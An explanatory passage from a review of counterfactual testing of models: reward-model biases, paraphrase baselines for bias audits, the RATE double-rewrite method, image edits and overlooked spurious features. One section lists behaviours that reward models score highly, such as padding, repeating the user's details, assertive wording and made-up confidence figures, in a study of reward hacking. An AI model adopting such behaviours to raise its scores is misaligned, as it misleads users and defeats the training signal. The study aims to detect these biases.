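The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. The agreement rates in the paper imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, less than the 25% expected if they had picked answers at random. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at about 57%, but three of the researchers cast those votes because the questions required expertise.

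To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. But they usually rejected jargon in the edited pairs, where little else differed. In the training data, answers with jargon may have had other merits, such as more expertise, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward the jargon itself.

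Across the five features, having more of a feature in the edited pairs had an average correlation of −0.12 with winning the human vote and +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on edited answers, which reduced their preference for most of the features.

### Features that were not on the list

Newer reward models still have some of these preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led a standard ranking of reward models. Length, flattery and overconfidence still affected the scores. The scores also depended on the order of the answers and on styles typical of particular language models, neither of which is among Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features.

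An automated search can find stranger biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often preferred answers with redundant spacing, which few people would think to test for, and answers containing invented information.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to propose features that a reward model may rely on. The language model is given a question, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, and it writes short explanations such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Each explanation is then tested by editing the answers. It passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score.

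The explainer first learned the format from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o. It then generated explanations for 4,000 more pairs of answers, and further training favoured those that passed both edits. The reward model stayed fixed. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed on 300 new pairs of answers, using the smallest of three explainers. The first column shows results for an earlier method that selects from a fixed list of attributes.

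| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

More than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed. The test is also lenient, because a change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass. RewardExplainer clearly exceeds that rate, but the fixed list does not.

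In one example, a reward model gave wrong answers to a math question higher scores when they included steps. The question asks for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is −1. One answer works through several steps to reach 24 and scores 4.8. The other says 4, with no working, and scores 2.4. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

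Another example is less convincing. The proposed behaviour was answering the question before adding context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the original answer confusingly suggested that they have wings. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning raised the score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this sentence also corrected the answer, so the gain can't be credited to the order alone.

To look for reward hacking, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining explanations into six behaviours:

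- padding an answer with repetition;
- using more polished or formal language;
- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- adding related topics that nobody asked about;
- using more assertive wording;
- adding precise estimates of uncertainty.

The first three resemble length, jargon and flattery, but they are not independent confirmation, because the explainer's training data included edited answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

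The last two behaviours show that a broad category can hide separate effects. In the researchers' example, the plain answer is that a user can expect about 70% accuracy from an updated model. The assertive version changes "can" to "should", which makes the answer sound more certain. The other version sounds more careful because it adds that the estimate holds with roughly 80–90% confidence, a figure that nothing in the question supports. The reward model appears to favour both changes, so a test of "confidence" as a single feature could average the two effects and find almost nothing.

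Keeping only pairs on which people disagreed with the reward model adds human judgement, but that judgement is about the whole pair, not individual features. A reward model might prefer the worse of two answers because it misses a factual error, while also scoring polished language slightly higher. The polish would pass both edit tests and count as a possible cause of the mistake, even if removing it would not have changed which answer the model preferred.

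## How can the effect of a feature be separated from the effect of editing?

Most edits change more than the feature under test. For example, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of an answer also corrected the answer. An editor can change a feature only by changing particular words or pixels, and the generator often makes other changes that nobody requested. The black-box model responds to all of these changes together.

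*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that judge answers, splits the effect of a rewrite on the judge's score into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other side effects of the rewriting, and random variation in the judge's scores. An examiner can observe only the sum of these parts. Checking that the correct label still applies after the rewrite, as UNMASK does with a second language model, guards against accidental changes to the quality being judged but not against the other side effects.

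### One feature, many wordings

In causal inference terms, the feature is a treatment and the edit delivers it. Referring to "the effect" of a treatment assumes that every way of delivering it has the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. This assumption often fails for text. A prompt can indicate that a patient is female with the word "female", with pronouns or with a first name. A model may respond differently to each, in which case gender has no single effect on the model. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls every edit to a prompt a compound treatment, because each edit combines the feature with the wording that conveys it.

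Yang and colleagues take three possible responses from epidemiology. The first is to define the edit more narrowly, for instance by testing only what happens when "female" replaces "male". The second is to try several wordings and check whether their effects are similar, as when the hiring tests changed pronouns in some versions and first names in others. The third is to accept an average effect over wordings. Yang and colleagues choose a form of the third and test whether the average exceeds the effect of harmless rewording.

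### Longer hair and an unwanted beard

Images have the same problem, and it can hide a real effect. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) examined two classifiers that label faces as male or female. They used a GAN to make 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. To change an attribute, they moved the face's code in the direction associated with it. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They reduced this by making each direction perpendicular to those of the other attributes.

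When Balakrishnan and colleagues edited images of faces to test gender classifiers, lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the beards explain the result for men. Long hair probably pushes a classifier towards "female" and a beard towards "male", so the two changes can cancel. Someone who assumed that only hair length had changed would have concluded that the classifiers ignore it in men.

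To measure what else had changed, they had five people rate each image on eight scales, including facial hair, makeup, age and how fake the image looked. A regression then predicted the classifiers' errors from all the rated attributes at once, so the estimated effect of hair length was adjusted for differences in facial hair. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all affected the errors, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Earlier tests on portraits of members of parliament had found the most errors for dark-skinned women, but almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair.

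The 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200. The regression also works only if its form fits the data, it includes every relevant attribute, and no included attribute is a consequence of the one under study. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that they had left out a relevant attribute, earrings, which the generator tended to add when they made a dark-skinned man look female.

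Newer generators have the fault too. Many diffusion models predict the noise in an image twice, once without a description of the picture and once with it, and combine the two:

ε = (1 − ω)·ε(no description) + ω·ε(description).

Raising the weight ω makes an edit more visible, but it strengthens every attribute listed in the description, including the person's apparent age and sex, and not just the requested smile. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which an edit meant only to add a smile also makes the face look older and adds glasses.

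One method gives one weight to the attributes that should change and another to the rest. When the patient's sex was edited in chest X-rays, the usual method shifted a separate classifier's accuracy on the other attributes by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 points using two weights. This removes much of the problem for the attributes listed, but someone still has to list them and decide which should stay the same.

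### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

As a baseline, Yang and colleagues make a second, harmless edit of the same size and see whether the model reacts more strongly to the first. This remedy doesn't require a list of side effects.

The first test used 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient whose gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender words changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 14.9% of cases. When GPT-5.2 instead paraphrased one sentence of each original question, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.272), so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

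A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). The smaller model's result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a true excess of 3 points would also fit the data.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. In one test, Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens (words or pieces of words) from 5% to 60%, and the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. So they tell GPT-5.2 what share of the tokens to change, measure the result and let it try again, up to 50 times. For one patient's message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat"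 intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style affect language models' medical decisions. It contains 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs tests or a referral. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. Testing two Llama 3.1 models with five measures of change gave 120 comparisons between the effect of an edit and the effect of paraphrasing. Only 5 showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

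All five came from the colourful-language edit and the smaller model, and they concern only two of the three questions. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 2 showed an effect beyond paraphrasing. The paraphrases for the colourful-language edit were sometimes too mild, because GPT-5.2 couldn't reword a short message as heavily as the edit had. Yang and colleagues don't expect this to explain the effect, since half of these paraphrases made at least 97% of the intended change.

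The count of 5 in 120 also makes the case against the original findings look stronger than it is, because some of the comparisons had almost no chance of finding an effect. When asked about tests or referrals, the smaller model answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so its yes-or-no answers varied too little to reveal much. The gender edits also did not stand out on more sensitive measures. That is better evidence, but it still comes from only 100 descriptions.

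The method can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. As a control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and the fifth was borderline.

A simpler control is to run the same prompt repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the effect exceeded this random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop. The drop still suggests that repeating a prompt is too weak a control, because it doesn't measure the effect of changing the wording.

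### Why probabilities reveal more than changed answers

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate, the share of answers that change, records nothing. Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the more sensitive measures, compares the two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

JSD = ½·KL(P ‖ M) + ½·KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and at most 1. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02. Because every prompt contributes a value, small shifts that recur across many prompts can add up to clear evidence.

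To test for gender stereotypes, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words in 4,472 professional biographies and asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession. Half the biographies were of professors and half were of nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The swap changed the answers only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so someone who looked only at changed answers might call the models unbiased. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in how often answers changed was not significant for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.093), but Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) still showed a clear effect (p = 0.00002).

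Neither the flip rate nor JSD shows which profession gained. For that, Yang and colleagues used the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse", and fitted

Δ = β·d + noise.

Here Δ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. If a model had given "professor" a probability of 50%, that would reduce it to 38%. But the models' log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the probability was rarely near 50%, and a shift of half a unit almost never changed the answer.

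Swapping gender words in both directions also cancels any side effect of editing that is the same each way. Suppose that any swap raises the log-odds of "professor" by 0.2, perhaps because the text becomes slightly odd, and that gender itself shifts them by 0.5, down for female and up for male. Swaps to female then change the log-odds by −0.3 and swaps to male by +0.7. With equal numbers of each, β is (−0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.5, which is the effect of gender alone.

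These measures need the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Yang and colleagues note that some commercial models, such as Claude, don't provide them. Someone testing such a model has to either check only whether the answer changes or estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

### How far the criticism reaches

A model that reacts to any rewording will change some decisions after every edit, so a raw flip rate is weak evidence of the edited feature's effect. Measures that ignore the direction of a change have the same problem, because they are above zero even when an edit has no effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swaps one detail at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. In repeat runs of the same profiles with 100 respondents, chance alone produces an average absolute shift of about 0.09 standard deviations.

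Directional effects are harder to dismiss as random sensitivity to wording, which changes about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. The hiring, loan and admissions results rest on McNemar's test, which already allows for this, so random sensitivity alone can't explain them.

However, a wording that consistently pushes decisions one way could produce a directional effect, and Yang and colleagues found such wordings. They repeated a 2021 study in which GPT-2 had refused pain treatment more often to some racial groups. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender showed a significant difference in the average probability of refusal. Paraphrasing the patient's description shifted that average significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons. Even adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" shifted it for all eight groups.

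Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording. Their results show only that this is possible. A paraphrase changes the style of a description, whereas the descriptions of an Asian and a Hispanic patient share a template and differ only in a few demographic details. The effect of style may therefore be the same for both patients and cancel out when they are compared. Repeating the racial comparison in several neutral wordings would be more informative.

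The choice of baseline can determine whether a test finds an effect. In a later test of the same model, changing the patient from White to Asian changed the log-odds of treatment by −0.087 compared with adding a neutral sentence (p < 0.001), but by only −0.004 compared with a paraphrase (p = 0.427). Every swap went from White to another group, so no opposite swaps could cancel side effects. Using the paraphrase as the baseline therefore subtracted any directional effect of paraphrasing from the effect of race, which is right only if changing the race has the same side effect.

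A third reanalysis shows that a comparison can miss an effect when it ignores direction. It covered 70 decisions about people, such as whether to grant a request, and 14 changes of age, race or gender. On the larger Llama model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 changes stood out from paraphrasing on the measures used, which ignored whether an edit made a favourable decision more or less likely.

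Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds by 1 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half. A test that compares only the size of the changes would find no difference, even though only race shifts the log-odds in a consistent direction. The published figures don't show whether this happened, but comparing the averages of the signed changes would.

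The paraphrase baseline also assumes that paraphrases preserve meaning. A new word in a medical description can change how serious a symptom sounds, and the model may be right to change its output. Such paraphrases raise the baseline, so a targeted edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the model ignores the feature.

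### Rewriting twice

A paraphrase estimates how much editing in general disturbs a model. Another approach is to compare two edited texts, so that both carry the same disturbance. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models. A language model rewrites an answer to remove a feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back. *RATE* compares these two rewrites rather than comparing either with the original.

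Suppose a flattering answer scores 5.0, a rewrite without the flattery scores 3.5, and a second rewrite that restores the flattery scores 4.2. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5. But the original and the second rewrite are both flattering and still differ by 0.8, so something else about the rewriting must have lowered the score, perhaps a blander style. Both rewrites share that style, so their difference, 4.2 − 3.5 = 0.7, is a better estimate of the flattery's effect.

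Write R for the score and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For each answer, RATE computes

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature;
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The average of the first quantity estimates the feature's effect on answers that had it, and the average of the second estimates its effect on answers that lacked it. The two effects can differ, so Reber and colleagues report both, along with an overall average weighted by the number of answers in each group.

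The RATE paper tests its method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. The researchers added typing errors only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews, it also corrected the errors without being asked. One review with errors scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of 0.

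Across the collection, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. This test is favourable to RATE because GPT-4o corrects typing errors whichever way it changes the first letter.

A second test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier's score, an effect that should also be close to zero. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. RATE's estimate remained near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also small but drifted downwards. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews gave a large estimate that grew with the correlation.

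On several leading reward models, that simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of the models was designed to have less length bias than an older one. RATE estimated a smaller improvement than the simple comparison did, partly because it also estimated less bias in the older model. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

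Image researchers use the same idea. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) compares an edited face with the generator's own reconstruction of the original, so that both images contain the generator's artifacts. The dermatology audit compares two generated variants for the same reason, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs of answers also consist of two successive rewrites. Xia and colleagues reverse each edit and measure how much the result differs from the original image, which shows how much the editing changed besides the intended attribute.

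### When the second rewrite misleads

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's other changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. The second is that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The second assumption fails if, for example, flattery raises the score more in polished prose. RATE then measures flattery's effect in GPT-4o's polished prose, which may differ from its effect in the original answers.

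The proof also treats the other changes as a fresh draw from the same distribution each time, so they can't accumulate from one rewrite to the next. It takes for granted, too, that the second rewrite fully restores the feature. The scores in the flattery example can't reveal whether these conditions hold. At least three different explanations fit them:

| What the rewriter did | True effect of flattery | Other changes after one rewrite | Other changes after two |
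|---|---|---|---|
| Made all its other changes the first time | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Made half of them each time | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Restored only half of the flattery | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

All three cases produce scores of 5.0, 3.5 and 4.2, so RATE gives an estimate of 0.7 each time. That estimate is correct only in the first case. In the third, the single-rewrite estimate of 1.5 is closer to the truth.

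The second rewrite can also add more of the feature than the original had. In one sample from the *RATE* paper, the dataset labels an answer as negative although it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. Rewriting the answer to be positive barely changed its score, from 0.100 to 0.102. Rewriting that version to be negative changed the phrase to "disappointing example" and reduced the score to 0.051. RATE's estimate for this answer is therefore 0.051, compared with 0.002 from a single rewrite, but most of the difference comes from negativity that the original didn't contain. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment is poorly defined for neutral text, and recommend reading samples of the rewrites.

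### Changes that follow the feature

Neither remedy removes a side effect that appears and disappears with the feature. If lengthening a man's hair adds a beard and shortening it removes the beard, a double edit still leaves the beard on only one side of the comparison. A harmless edit of the same size wouldn't help, because it wouldn't add a beard. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues give a similar example of an answer whose length changes with its clarity. RATE would attribute the effect of the length change to clarity.

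*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes between the natural and isolated effects of a feature. The natural effect includes the effect of everything that usually accompanies the feature, such as the optimism that tends to come with humour in film scripts. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the feature while the rest of the language follows the same distribution in both groups. A company may need the natural effect if it wants to know how a model treats humorous scripts, but it needs the isolated effect to find out whether the model relies on the humour itself.

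Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect from existing texts by adjusting for a numerical summary of everything except the feature. The summary always leaves something out, so they calculate how much the omission could matter:

error ≤ σ·ν·C_Y·C_D.

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the feature and the summary, and ν grows as the feature becomes easier to predict from the summary. The examiner has to choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted language would improve the prediction of the outcome and of the feature. If the estimated effect is 0.7 and σ and ν are both 2, the omitted language can't reverse the sign of the effect as long as C_Y × C_D stays below 0.175 (0.7/4). A more detailed summary usually lowers σ but raises ν, so adding detail doesn't always make the estimate more reliable.

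An edit can also change too little. A gender swap replaces pronouns and words such as "male", but a biography may still imply the person's gender through hobbies or career history. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed explicit gender words from prompts and changed the model's internal representation of gender instead. In four simulated decision tasks, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis, this method consistently showed that the model depended substantially on protected attributes, even where word swaps had suggested little or no dependence. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an examiner of a black-box model can't use it to check a null result from a word swap.

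## Which spurious features go unnoticed?

Even a perfect edit can leave a model's output unchanged when the model relies on the edited feature. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "wolf" if it contains snow or a collar, perhaps because many wolves in its training photos wore tracking collars. If a photo contains both, replacing only the snow with grass doesn't change the label, and neither does removing only the collar. It would be wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores snow and collars, because removing both at once changes the label to "dog".

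Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that tests which remove one cause at a time systematically miss such causes. The paper is about components inside a network, such as neurons, but the same logic applies to input features.

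Suppose the classifier predicts "wolf" only when a photo contains both snow and a collar. Removing either one from the original photo changes the prediction, which reveals that the classifier relies on both. But an examiner who starts from a photo with neither and adds each one separately will see no change and miss both features.

### When either cue is enough

A classifier can behave in both ways without a rule for "or" or "and". Suppose snow and a collar each add 4 to the log-odds of "wolf", and the classifier outputs "wolf" when the total is above 0. The rest of the picture contributes −2 in photo A and −6 in photo B, where the animal looks more like a dog.

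| Cues present | Photo A | Answer | Photo B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and collar | 6 | wolf | 2 | wolf |
| Snow only | 2 | wolf | −2 | dog |
| Collar only | 2 | wolf | −2 | dog |
| Neither | −2 | dog | −6 | dog |

Either cue alone is enough to produce the label in photo A, but both are needed in photo B. The classifier relies on snow equally in the two photos, but removing the snow changes the label only in photo B, so someone who sees just the labels would miss this reliance in photo A.

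Scores solve the problem here, because each removal lowers the log-odds by 4 in both photos. Wang and Lu (2026) define reliance by scores in *Inference Dynamics*, counting a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class's raw score by more than a set threshold, whether or not the label changes. Probabilities are less informative than log-odds. In photo A, removing the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.998 to 0.88, and removing the collar as well lowers it to 0.12. The two cues have equal weight, but the collar appears to matter over six times as much because it was removed second.

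Mueller thinks causes inside neural networks usually add up like this, so each has a measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But log-odds don't help if two cues are redundant. For example, snow and a collar might both activate the same internal unit, which reaches its maximum with either one.

Four queries can distinguish these cases. Write s₁₁ for the score with both cues, s₁₀ with snow only, s₀₁ with the collar only and s₀₀ with neither, and compute

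s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀.

The result is 0 if the effects add up, as they do in both photos above. It is negative if the cues can replace each other and positive if each cue works only when the other is present. If the score is 5 for "wolf" and −5 for "dog", the result is −10 for the strict "or" classifier and +10 for the strict "and" classifier.

### Which combinations to test

Logicians call a set of features a sufficient reason if it guarantees the answer whatever the other features are, and a contrastive explanation if changing it alters the answer. Neither kind of set includes unnecessary features. For the "or" classifier, snow and the collar are each a sufficient reason, and the only contrastive explanation is the pair. For the "and" classifier, the pair is the only sufficient reason, and snow and the collar are each a contrastive explanation.

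In an example from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), changing feature 4 alters the model's answer, and so does changing feature 1 together with either feature 2 or feature 3. Someone who tested the features one at a time would find only feature 4 and conclude that the model ignores the other three.

A search for a decision-flipping variant has trouble with both patterns. With the "and" classifier, it can stop after removing the snow and leave the collar unchanged, unless the method forces later variants to differ from earlier ones. With the "or" classifier, it has to remove both the snow and the collar to flip the answer, which conflicts with a common standard for good variants. Delzer and Bender want a set of variants that together reveal every relevant feature, with each variant ideally changing a single concept.

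Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size, and the 172 candidate patterns that UNMASK found in MNLI have 14,706 pairs. Mueller recommends three measures that take less computation. One is a greedy search, which builds up a set of features step by step. The search would have to keep a feature removed even if removing it seemed to do nothing, because removing the collar has a visible effect only when the other feature is already gone.

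Another is to add features as well as remove them. Adding snow to a photo with neither cue changes the "or" classifier's answer to "wolf". The third is to use varied data, because removing a cue changes the answer when the photo shows only that cue. If 90 of 100 snowy photos also show a collar, removing the snow flips the other ten. An examiner should look at what those ten have in common before dismissing a flip rate of 10%.

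By default, Ravuru and Srivastava remove several suspected features together, which also guards against redundancy. Their stricter test lacks this safeguard because it removes one feature at a time. Interjections failed the stricter test for BERT, perhaps because BERT does not rely on them or because an insult left in the comment was enough to make it look toxic.

An examiner can also keep the suspected feature and remove everything else. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes algorithms that use only queries to look for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to reproduce the model's answer. For the "or" classifier, a patch of snow would be enough. However, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) notes that a single feature is rarely sufficient on its own, and no feature is sufficient even in that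 paper's simple linear model.

Real models do learn several shortcuts at once. In *MiMu* (2025), image classifiers trained with a misleading background were the least accurate, those trained with misleading watermarks were more accurate, and those trained with both fell in between. The researchers infer that the watermarks made the classifier rely less on the background, but they base this on accuracy rather than on edits that change one shortcut at a time. If they are right, a feature's importance depends on which other shortcuts the training data contained, and a weak shortcut could be easy to overlook beside a strong one.

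Changing a model's internal values can also give a false null result. Wang and Lu ran classifiers on a photo and on a copy without the cue. They then replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This reproduced most of the effect of removing the cue from the photo in early layers but did little in later ones, because the cue's influence no longer depended on that location. Someone who tried only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the cue didn't matter. Editing the photo itself avoids this problem.

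### Features planted by researchers

To find out how often a method misses a feature, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo and colleagues created such models by giving the training images of a single class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

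The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned the artefact. They added it to images that lacked it and counted how often a model's answer changed to the class associated with it. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- heat maps, from four attribution methods;
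- concept activation, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user specifies with examples;
- training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

Heat maps and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and examined the right images. They were much less reliable for blur, which concept activation did not consistently detect even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

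When the artefact was unknown, none of the three gave a reliable warning. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by explaining images without the artefact and comparing the explanations from spurious and normal models. For bone age, with the tag as the artefact, three of the four heat-map methods gave similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues describe scores in this range as weak similarity, meaning the maps differed, but conclude that the maps did not reveal the tag.

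Heat maps also gave false alarms. When a dog photo contained the tag, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could hardly tell which kind of model had produced the map.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, and warned half of them about possible spurious signals. Participants who weren't warned gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions, and 3 with any kind of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the models. With the warning, only concept activation lowered the median to 2.

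None of these explanations was an altered copy of an input, so the study doesn't show whether altered copies would also have missed the artefacts. The researchers checked their models with a targeted edit, which worked well because they knew what to add.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence of a spurious feature even if nobody notices it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, trained to predict from an explanation whether the explained model relied on a spurious feature.

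For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier used heat maps to identify spurious models with 98.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the artefact. It did almost as well on images from unaffected classes without the artefact, where a person could see nothing unusual in the maps. On a set of simpler shapes, its accuracy on such images was only 59.0% to 68.9%. Its overall accuracy was lower with concept-based explanations than with heat maps, at 56.9% to 74.4% across the two sets.

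The result shows that the information exists, but not that an examiner could use it. The second classifier learned from models with the same planted artefact as those in its test, so the feature was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in each image. An examiner with one unfamiliar model has no such collection of models, and would have to guess which artefact to plant to build one.

### Newer tests

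In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, so a classifier can use the direction of the view as a shortcut. The researchers simulated ten levels of correlation between view and diagnosis, then edited the view in test images to make variants.

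The edit changed the diagnosis for 11% of images when there was no correlation and for 47% when the correlation was strongest. On real images, the ten classifiers' accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the shortcut. The edit could miss a weak shortcut, because its effect would be hard to distinguish from the 11% that changed without any correlation. Some of that 11% may come from the edit altering more than the view. After a change of view, a separate classifier agreed with the original diagnosis only 72.6% of the time, though some of the disagreement comes from its own mistakes. The examiners also chose the view in advance, so they were testing a feature they already suspected.

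Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that doesn't start from a suspected feature. They trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four learned the shortcut, since they recognised the target significantly less often when the other sound was absent. The fifth, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did not.

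The method only needs to query the classifier. It silences short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output, then keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in these stretches, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

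| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned | What the method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | Speaking |
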